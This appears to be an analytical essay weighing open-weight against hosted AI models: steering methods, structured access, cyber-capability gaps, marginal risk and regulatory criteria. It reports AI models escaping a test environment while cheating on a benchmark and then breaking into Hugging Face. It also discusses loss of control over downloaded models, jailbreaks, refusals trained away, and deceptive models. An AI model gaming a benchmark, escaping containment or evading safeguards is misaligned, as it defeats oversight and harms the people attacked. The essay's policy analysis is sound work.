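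The simplest activation method in the comparison takes the average activations on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}})$$

If $\alpha$ is too small, nothing much happens. If it is too large, the model starts to write nonsense about bridges.

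Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, ran a similar comparison on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Their targets ranged from broad aims, such as sounding independent, to exact wordings, such as including the word "hooray". A judge model gave each answer up to 4 points for expressing the target ($c$), following the original instruction ($i$) and reading fluently ($f$). The team combined the three with a harmonic mean:

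$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer with scores of 4, 4 and 1 gets an overall score of 2, where an ordinary average would give it 3, so a method can't make up for broken English by mentioning the target a lot. The table shows some of the results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | All targets | Broad aims for personality | Exact wordings for sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
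| No steering | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 3.10 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Instruction with three examples | 3.12 | 3.10 | 2.71 |
| Adding the average difference in activations | 1.98 | 3.10 | 0.08 |
| Adding a direction learned by training | 2.56 | 3.04 | 1.64 |

Changing activations worked as well as prompting for broad aims but much worse for exact wordings. The medicines firm's problem is at least partly about exact wording.

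Later work has narrowed the gap without reversing the order. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* was unfair to sparse autoencoders, the networks that break activations down into recognisable patterns. With a better way of choosing and labelling the patterns, they got close to the benchmark's score for LoRA fine-tuning. However, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that activation methods still struggle to beat prompting, and proposes to improve them by copying what a prompt does to the activations. It also cites evidence that prompting, activation changes and small-scale fine-tuning all act like low-rank changes to the weights, the kind LoRA makes. If so, the three methods are more alike than Pope's list suggests.

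Training may well prove more robust than an instruction, and the medicines firm has good reason to hope so, but these experiments can't confirm it. They tested whether each method could put a trait into a model's answers when nobody was trying to remove it, whereas the firm wants to keep something out of the answers while some of its patients try to get it. Wu and colleagues list jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) among the weaknesses of existing methods, but they didn't measure how well each method resisted them. They also gave fine-tuning few examples, at most 144 per concept, and tested only small models.

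Prompting also works so well only because the original developer trained the model to follow instructions, and that developer decided which of a customer's instructions the model would refuse.

### What a developer without the weights is left with

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its engineers first sent the attack log to leading hosted models for help working out what the intruder had done. The log held more than 17,000 events, many of them real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The engineers then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would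 usually have taken days.

This is the best real case for the argument, but it supports only part of it. Hugging Face doesn't mention fine-tuning GLM-5.2 or changing its activations. As far as its account goes, the engineers only prompted the model. They needed a model that no outside company could stop from answering, and they were glad that the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left their systems. A host could meet the first need by exempting verified security teams, as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program partly does, but it couldn't keep the data on the team's own systems.

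In June 2026, Anthropic's customers learned how little control they had over whether a hosted model stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release. The company couldn't practically sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

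The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reports that Z.ai (Zhipu) launched GLM-5.2 the day after the order and cited the order as evidence that customers can't rely on American models. A firm with a downloaded model would have avoided the interruption, although a government could still ban the use of that copy.

How much fine-tuning developers can do depends on which models they are willing to use. In July 2023, Howard observed that only older, weaker commercial models offered fine-tuning and access to activations, and that no major commercial model came with its weights. He expected OpenAI to eventually offer some tuning of GPT-4, after giving itself more than a year's head start. Customers still can't tune the strongest closed models.

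However, the alternatives have improved a great deal. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that by August 2025, developers had shared more than 38,000 models derived from Mistral's, 140,000 from Meta's Llama and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen. Krikorian estimates that open models do about a third of the world's AI work. The model counts don't measure how many developers changed a model to make it safer, and probably only a small minority did. But they suggest that different rules would have very different effects. Making OpenAI or Google guard their own weights more closely would take nothing from these developers, while banning the publication of capable models would take away the main thing they build on.

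### From the labs' access to everyone's

Belrose argued against a pause in AI research, partly because it would leave safety researchers testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Neither she nor Pope was asking for anyone to get more access. In her essay, the people who can read and change every weight are those who already have them. OpenAI keeps all of that control when it stops selling fine-tuning to its customers.

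To reach a conclusion about customers, the argument needs another premise: AI becomes safer overall when more people have strong control over it.

This argument has some merit. AI Frontiers argues that the companies deploying a model know better than researchers at a large technology company how it needs to perform in a clinic or a law office. A medicines firm, for example, knows its patients, will probably be blamed if the model harms one of them, and has good reason to use its control well. Outside safety researchers would also benefit from wider access, because a developer that withholds its best model leaves them studying weaker ones, as Belrose feared a pause would do to all safety researchers.

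But the white-box argument applies whatever the aim is. If gradient descent makes it easy to train a model never to discuss doses, it makes it about as easy to train one never to refuse. Pope came close to this point when he argued that jailbreaks aren't evidence that AI is hard to control, because the model is following whoever last applied a control technique. On that view, a user who removes a model's safeguards has successfully controlled it.

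Howard accepts that an open model can never offer the same safety guarantees as an approved closed model trained in exactly the same way, because anyone can fine-tune it for anything. Byrnes argues that an easy technical method of controlling AI wouldn't stop everyone from building dangerous AI. Some people would build it to win a war or impress investors, some because they regard AI as the next step of evolution, and some just to see what happens.

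The premise seems reasonable for a product like the medicines firm's, where poor control harms a limited number of people and the firm is accountable for it. It is hard to defend for a model that could help one person cause a pandemic, because a thousand careful users don't offset the harm that person could do. The premise also supports hosted fine-tuning better than publishing weights. A good tuning service can provide most of what the firm wants, and the host can at least try to turn away a customer who wants to remove the model's refusals.

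### Concentrated power

Howard and Pope also feared what a few companies or governments could do if restricted access meant that only they had the strongest AI. This worry doesn't depend on whether downstream developers make models safer.

Howard was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. He argued that the only way to be sure nobody misuses a general-purpose model is to let the public use it only through a narrow service. People inside the company would still have the full model, and if AI became extremely powerful, everyone who cared about money or power would try to get it too. Some would spend the roughly $100 million that a leading model then cost to train. Others would resort to bribery, blackmail or theft, or take jobs at the companies and agencies in charge. The public would be left with a service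 whose owner could influence what people believe and censor whatever it liked. Howard thought that such large differences in power had historically ended in violence and the subjugation of whole societies.

Pope started from the premise that AI is easy to control. Societies have so far depended on the fact that nobody can buy unlimited loyal intelligence. A government with cheap, obedient AI could have it read every citizen's messages and decide whom to imprison, and Pope thought GPT-4 was already good enough for much of the reading. This risk grows as white-box methods for controlling AI improve.

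He distinguished between regulation that concentrates power and regulation that spreads it. He wrote that a pause binding every leading lab equally would probably spread power by letting others catch up, while one binding half of them would help the other half. He was more worried about a panel that had to approve each new use of AI, since it could veto whatever it disliked, and he wanted any such body confined to narrow safety grounds. He also wanted to prevent long-lasting, extreme gaps between the AI available to the public and to elites. Cheap API access to the best models would partly achieve this without anyone publishing weights.

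Howard tied the concentration of power more closely to access, arguing that companies with the full model can build the next one faster because they can fine-tune it, use its activations and change its weights directly. Labs do now use AI to speed up their own work. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with Claude Code and that OpenAI had one of its models cut the cost of serving its products by 20%. But other companies can buy Claude Code too. Being able to edit weights probably gives a lab no more of an advantage than its chips, staff and early use of unreleased models do, and a right to fine-tune wouldn't give customers any of those.

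Howard's argument also has a central problem. He concentrates on the case where AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, because otherwise licensing would be little more than a nuisance. If AI does become that powerful, an open release gives that power to everyone, and Howard's answer is that most people are good and will use it to protect each other. That may work for software flaws, which defenders can find and fix, but it is much less reassuring where one attack could kill many people before anyone had built a defence. He does show that keeping the weights inside a few companies has a political downside, which defenders of restriction need to consider.

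### The open letter of July 2026

The industry took up many of these points in the summer of 2026, when American officials were considering how to respond to Chinese open-weight models. On Friday 24 July, 25 organisations signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's copy lists Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and Mozilla among them. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX joined over the weekend. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft's later copy lists about 270, including Amazon. Anthropic did not sign.

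The signatories made claims about competition and claims about safety, and not all of them depend on published weights.

| Claim | Subject | Does it depend on open weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups and public bodies can build on advanced models without training their own | Competition | No, an API allows this too, on the host's terms |
| Rivalry among developers, clouds and chip makers lowers prices | Competition | Largely, because any cloud can then host the same model |
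| Customers avoid depending on one provider and keep what they build | Competition | Yes, for a customer with a tuned model |
| Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Safety | Partly, because a host can serve verified defenders |
| Many researchers can find flaws and develop safeguards | Safety | Partly, because a host can give researchers deeper access |
| A few closed models create single points of failure | Both | No, more closed rivals would also help |

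The claims about competition are stronger than the others. For example, customers who tuned GPT-4.1 models are about to lose them. Even Anthropic agrees that open weights widen access and give customers more control.

The Hugging Face break-in supported the signatories' argument about defenders, as well as their remark that closed models are "not inherently safe". The attackers were OpenAI's own models, which Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) describes as having escaped from a test environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Restricting public access to weights would not have prevented that. But one investigation can't show that open release generally helps defenders more than attackers, and Hugging Face expressly declined to treat its experience as an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

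The claim about safeguards rests on an analogy with open-source software, where many people can inspect the code and fix the flaws they find. The analogy works when the person running the model wants the fix. If a researcher discovers that an open model writes insecure code, the medicines firm will install a corrected version. The analogy fails for refusals, because the person they are meant to stop can keep the old version or train the refusals away. The signatories acknowledged that the original developer can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they didn't explain how better safeguards would reach those copies.

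Axios observed that how a company makes money largely predicts its position on open weights. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, and a cloud provider can charge for hosting a model it didn't train. The number of signatories is therefore weak evidence about safety, though they may still be right. Signing also required little of companies, because the letter asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and didn't commit any company to publishing anything.

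## The argument for restricting who holds the weights

The companies that signed the July letter conceded that a developer can't control weights once it has published them. People who want to restrict access to weights base most of their argument on this concession. A company can change a hosted model's price, filters, customer list and training whenever it likes, but it can't take back published weights. Supporters of restriction therefore want regulators to examine each release of weights beforehand, and to treat it as more important than any later decision by the company.

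### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, set out the theory behind this position. A trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy and inspect, but a developer can let people use the model without giving them the file. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens some of the rooms in a building. His main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only to approved customers. OpenAI sorted their planned uses into those it considered safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case.

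He divided the controls into two kinds. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. A developer that wanted to keep customers from using its model for medical diagnosis could remove medical texts from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who planned to offer diagnoses. Vetting does less damage to the model, and the firm with the medicines product might still get access. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model to undo the use controls, or from building a copy without them.

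Publishing only part of a model doesn't work well as a compromise. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers feared would give offensive replies. They published the weights but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either couldn't run the chatbot or found replacement code online and got it working. Giving the weights only to trusted people is unreliable too, because any of them can pass on a copy. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download.

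Structured access can include more than a chat window. Shevlane wanted hosts to offer fine-tuning after checking what the customer planned to change. He also suggested that hosts run outside researchers' tools on a model's internals and send back the results, as NDIF now does for open models. Someone who accepts his argument can still regret that OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Some people worried about the power structured access leaves with AI companies, and Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access.

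### What a developer loses on release

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, correct it or withdraw it. Monitoring matters most for dangers that nobody expected. If one account splits a harmful project into fifty innocent-looking requests, a company hosting the model at least has all fifty in one place. The developer of a downloaded model has to wait to hear about the misuse from a victim, a researcher or the police.

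A developer that finds a flaw in a model after releasing the weights can do little about it. Only people who want a corrected version will install it, and the developer can't switch off the old copies the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The paper lists much the same powers and describes their loss on release as permanent. A stolen copy of a closed model's weights is beyond the developer's control in the same way, so the argument also supports security rules for developers' own computers.

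### A worked example

How much these powers are worth depends on how likely a model is to turn out dangerous after launch. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance that, a year after launch, someone discovers how to do serious harm with a model. If a company hosts the model, it withdraws it and the harm stops at 20 units. If the weights are public, people go on using their copies and the harm reaches 400. The expected harm is

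$$\text{hosted: } 0.05 \times 20 = 1 \qquad \text{published: } 0.05 \times 400 = 20$$

Publishing therefore adds 19 units of expected harm. It is better than permanent hosting if it provides over 19 more units of benefit than hosting would. Some benefits of publishing are hard to provide through hosting. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. The chance that such a model is dangerous is presumably far below 5%, so the same calculation would favour publishing it.

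The company has a third option, which is to host the model for a year and publish it only if no danger has come to light. Let $B$ be the extra benefit of publishing, arriving evenly over five years. Waiting gives up the first year's share, and in the 5% of cases where the model proves dangerous the company never publishes it. The expected result is

$$0.95 \times 0.8B - 1$$

The table gives the net result of each choice for three values of $B$.

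| Extra benefit of publishing | Host permanently | Publish at once | Host for a year, then publish if safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | −10 | 6.6 |
| 30 | −1 | 10 | 21.8 |
| 100 | −1 | 80 | 75 |

If the benefit is 30 units, publishing at once beats permanent hosting, but waiting beats both. Immediate publication becomes the best choice only when the benefit passes about 79 units, roughly four times the harm it is expected to add. Irreversibility should therefore matter even to someone fairly optimistic about a model, because a company that hosts the model first can still publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are published.

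The result depends heavily on the 5%, which nobody can estimate well. At 0.5%, publishing adds only 1.9 units of expected harm. Waiting also helps only if a year of hosting reveals the danger, and it may not, since customers of a hosted model can't retrain it as freely as an attacker with the weights could. The example also assumes that nobody else publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime, which is doubtful, at least for hacking.

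### How far behind open models are

AISI estimated the gap in cyberattack skills between the best open and closed models at four to seven months. The two figures come from different tests.

In one test, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It then compared the open model's release date with those of closed models that scored about the same. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In the other test, models had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

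AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer tests of that kind, and the simulated network had no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly shorter. Two closed models released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in hacking, and in July AISI couldn't tell whether open models would follow.

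AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, reports that the latest model from the Chinese company Moonshot matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot published its model's weights in November, so the gap was about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the abilities of freely available models have risen. The result is more striking because, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) before publishing it.

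Other estimates differ partly because people measure the lag between different dates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days since a public closed model first reached an open model's score on a general test of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had come out in those 29 days.

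The same thing explains much of a longer estimate for cyber skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They put the gap at six to seven months, but warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by Raschka's method it was only about four months behind at release. For general ability, the research group Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

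| Measure | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months at release |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months at release |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months in October 2026 |
| Epoch AI, general index | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
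| Raschka, general index | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |

These figures may make open models look slightly better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. One likely reason is that developers train, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public tests.

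In the worked example, the host withdrew its model after a year. If downloadable models lag hosted ones by four to seven months, another company's equally capable model would already have been downloadable for at least five months. That model might not pose the same danger, though it probably would if the danger were hacking skills. Withholding weights therefore delays the spread of an ability more than it prevents it.

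### What a few months are worth

Anthropic tried to use such a delay by giving Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic staff, reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. When it was published, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this account, but 10,000 is a lot of flaws to find before attackers get a similar tool.

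An attacker who finds a flaw must still work out how to exploit it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases. With about $1,000 of computing, it could produce a web page that read a visitor's files and stole saved passwords as soon as the page loaded.

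A months-long head start for defenders can also help attackers, if the published fixes show them where to look for vulnerabilities. The head start is most useful for software that updates itself within hours, and much less useful for a hospital machine that nobody has updated since last year.

### Would the harm happen anyway?

Opponents of restriction object that a release should be judged only by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this objection in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted anyone claiming that open models help with a threat such as bioweapons to compare those models with closed ones and with a web search, and to account for existing defences. They applied this standard to earlier studies of misuse and found the evidence insufficient to establish the marginal risk for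 most kinds of harm.

The objection can change the answer in the worked example. Suppose 90% of the later harm would happen anyway because attackers could get an equally good model elsewhere. Withholding the weights then prevents only 1.9 units of expected harm, and a benefit of 2 is enough to justify publishing.

There is now better evidence on hacking. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the network attack's 32 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. On a test of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full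 control of the target, while the strongest models did so about half the time.

Kimi K3 therefore added nothing over the best closed models but a measurable amount over the open models already available. The comparison with open models seems more relevant to an attacker whom the closed companies would block. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the public doesn't get those versions.

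But a marginal-risk test needs a fixed starting point, because a regulator who compares each release only with the last open model will approve almost any series of small steps. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out within about five months, and a regulator could have judged each one a modest step beyond its predecessor and approved all four. Over that time, open models went from stalling a third of the way through a poorly defended network to matching Mythos 5 on better defended ones.

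People misuse closed models too. After the US government's October 2023 order on AI, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that many concerns about open models also apply, to varying degrees, to closed ones. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's models. A company that hosts a model can miss misuse or profit from ignoring it, but it can act once it learns of the problem. Misuse of closed models therefore reduces the advantage of restriction without removing it. The size of that advantage depends on how well hosted safeguards work. In simple tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time and never got past Claude's.

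The objection about other countries is harder to answer, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka found the best American one about three months behind them. If the United States alone banned publishing weights, attackers would probably lose nothing, since they could download the better Chinese models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that open weights create these safety problems but argues that a ban would leave the whole field to China. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American companies that produce open models meeting set standards of performance and safety. He also expects the two countries to agree on rules more easily if both have advanced open models to regulate.

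Hedlin's argument holds against a ban by one country. It is weaker against an agreement between the countries that matter, and it barely applies to guarding the weights of the strongest closed models, which are still more capable than anything the public can download. Moonshot's decision to reduce its model's hacking ability suggests that at least one Chinese company sees some reason for restraint. The United States considered a ban in the summer of 2026, but Mozilla reports that it decided against one.

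### Defenders need models too

AISI's researchers use open weights for some of their safety work, and Hugging Face's investigators needed a model they could run privately. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their own systems.

AISI estimated that one full run at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help both defenders and attackers, because they allow a small charity to have a model check its website and a criminal to attack thousands of websites.

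Attackers usually have an easier job than defenders. When Firefox has a flaw, Mozilla has to get a fix to about 200 million users, while an attacker needs only a few who haven't received it. Open weights help defenders who need privacy or independence more than those who only need a capable model, because a verified security team can often use a better model through a hosted service.

### Waiting for the first disaster

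Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, argues on political grounds against banning open models in advance. It says governments resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster but overreact once one has happened. If criminals use an open model to do billions of dollars of damage, a ban will follow without years of campaigning. Biological attacks are more frightening, but most people who attempt them are incompetent, and the median death toll on Wikipedia's list of such attacks by non-state groups is zero. AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably come first and serve as a warning.

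The essay admits a serious weakness. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempt while an attack would still be small.

Releasing weights is also irreversible. A ban passed after the first attack would stop the next release, but the attacker's model would stay on every computer that already had it, as would any stronger model published while the government was deciding. Waiting for an attack before passing a ban works only if none of those models can help with something much worse. Waiting may be a reasonable bet for hacking, where people can repair most of the damage, but it is a poor one for engineered diseases.

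### Loss of control over a downloaded model

Some safety researchers worry less about criminals than about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against everyone's wishes and nobody can stop it. They argue that there is no plan for preventing this with downloaded models. Most researchers working on AI control assume that the operator wants to keep the system under control and will monitor it, limit what it can reach and shut it down when it misbehaves. Someone who downloads a model may do none of this, and a few people will deliberately try to make it cause harm. In April 2023 an anonymous programmer set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It failed, but people will presumably try the same with more capable models.

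A common reply is that closed models will run into the problem first. Astral Codex Ten argues that if the leading closed models are under control, there will be about six months to warn people and prepare before open models catch up. Large AI companies also own far more chips than a person running one downloaded copy, so a rogue system would face many more systems working against it.

A lot has to go right for this to work. A company that sees alarming behaviour in an unreleased model has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and researchers don't agree on what behaviour would count as a serious warning. Even after a clear warning, a single developer that released its weights anyway could undo everyone else's restraint. Six months is little time to pass a law in one country, let alone agree on rules among several. The essay also accepts that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so it is unclear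 how far anyone could trust the closed models as defenders.

Testing a model before release can't fully establish what it will be able to do, because people can add abilities to it afterwards. In early 2025, a research project called s1 took an open-weight Qwen model that Alibaba had published the previous September and trained it on 1,000 worked examples to reason at length before answering. Its results in competition mathematics improved greatly. Regulators who approve a release therefore have to guess what people will be able to make the model do two years later, with training methods that may not exist yet.

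AISI has outlined methods that could reduce the risk through training, safeguards, auditing and control over access, though it accepts that none guarantees safety. These methods do little about a copy already running on a private machine. A government could make it a crime to possess the weights, but it would have to search people's computers to enforce the law, and decades of laws against film piracy haven't stopped it.

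## The argument that capability, the company or the use matters more than access

A model that could design a pandemic pathogen would be dangerous even if it stayed on one company's computers, while a model that can only diagnose disease in cassava leaves is safe to publish. For this reason, many people who work on AI regulation want rules to depend on what a model can do. Others would first consider how much computing was used to train it, which company built it, or what someone uses it for. Both groups generally accept that access makes a difference, but they don't think it should decide which models or companies a law covers.

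### Tested capability and training compute

Under a capability rule, a developer's obligations depend on tests of how well its model can, for example, break into computers or help someone make a biological weapon. Such a rule applies to dangerous closed models but not to harmless open ones. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls this easier to justify in law than a rule based on openness, because regulators generally care about foreseeable harm and not about how a company licenses its product.

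But somebody has to decide which models to test before anyone knows the results. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that dangerous abilities will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts disagree about which test results should cause concern. If a bad result brings new legal duties, a developer also has a reason not to look for one. Compulsory testing removes that incentive only for developers the law already requires to test, so a capability rule needs some other criterion for deciding who must test.

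Training compute is the measure most often proposed, and some laws already use it. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations if the computing cost at least $100 million. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at that threshold. Most supporters defended it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

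The weakness of this approach became clear shortly before and after the veto. OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which work through a problem before answering. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1-mini was almost certainly below the threshold, yet it beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. Such models also do better with more computing time to answer a question, and that computing happens after training. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together, none of which would reach the threshold alone.

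It is also hard to agree on what to count. Developers used to spend about 99% of training compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers put the share of later training at 10 to 20%. Suppose a developer uses $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations for pretraining, and later training makes up 15% of the total:

$$\frac{9 \times 10^{25}}{1-0.15} \approx 1.06 \times 10^{26}$$

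A model can be above a compute threshold if later training counts and below it if only pretraining does. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing used to generate training data. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models.

### The company and the use

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company, for example through a law covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced AI. They expected only five to ten American firms to be building the most advanced systems. A regulator could examine how such a company guards its training methods, vets its staff and uses unreleased models internally, which testing a single model would not reveal.

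Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Under a model-based rule, it may be unclear whether a developer that fine-tunes an old model, joins it to another and gives it new software has to file a new report. A company-based rule could require the developer to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found, however it produced them.

A company might split itself into several smaller ones to stay below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already deal with this trick in banking and labour law, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. A larger gap in the rule is that someone who retrains a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars would fall far below the threshold.

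Supporters of use-based regulation want developers to be free to experiment and would apply rules where AI affects people's lives. A rule about dosage advice would apply to a medicines firm whether it used a hosted Gemini model or downloaded a Gemma model. The rule could also prevent harm from a weak model that no capability test would flag.

Use-based rules are less helpful when the user can't see the danger. A clinic is unlikely to discover that training has given its model a tendency to deceive people, and the model may deceive the clinic itself. Such rules can also apply very widely. Texas's HB 1709, a bill legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from many businesses that used AI in important decisions, such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its wording could have covered a business that merely advertised a job on social media,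 because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

The table applies the four criteria to particular cases.

| Case | Tested capability | Compute above $10^{26}$ | Company spending above $1 billion | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-mini in 2024 | Covered if the tests found a dangerous ability | Almost certainly not covered | Presumably covered | Covered only in regulated uses |
| A leading model used only inside its developer | Covered if testing must come before internal use | Probably covered | Covered | Covered only if the law includes internal use |
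| A downloaded model that one person retrains for hacking | Tests apply to the original release | Only the original model may be covered | Only the original developer may be covered | The hacking is already a crime |
| The medicines product, built on a small model | Probably not covered | Not covered | The firm is not covered | Covered |

A law could combine these criteria. It could use a company's spending to decide whether the company must test its models, use the test results to decide which models need more protection, and regulate ordinary products by how they are used.

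### Anthropic's position

Anthropic has become the best-known company arguing for a capability rule, partly because it was the only leading AI developer that didn't sign the July letter on open weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position on 27 July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering banning US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

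Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers it irrelevant whether such a government publishes its models. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

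On the second fear, he conceded that open-weight models "do potentially present a higher risk than closed models", for much the same reasons given by those who want to restrict weights. He still opposed the ban, arguing that it would bind law-abiding American businesses and do nothing about criminals.

He asked for three other measures:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. Amodei thinks China can't build stronger models than the United States without American chips.
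- **Action against distillation.** Governments should deter companies from collecting a stronger model's answers on an industrial scale to train their own.
- **Mandatory testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Testing would eventually have to be global, and Amodei thinks China might agree to it because biological weapons threaten China too. He wants tests to establish whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. He agreed with much of the July letter, but not with the claim that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He worries that in biology a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and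 distribute.

Only the testing proposal regulates models by capability. Chip controls restrict access to hardware, and action against distillation restricts how people may use a model's outputs. Anthropic's disagreement with supporters of closed weights is therefore partly about which kind of access to restrict.

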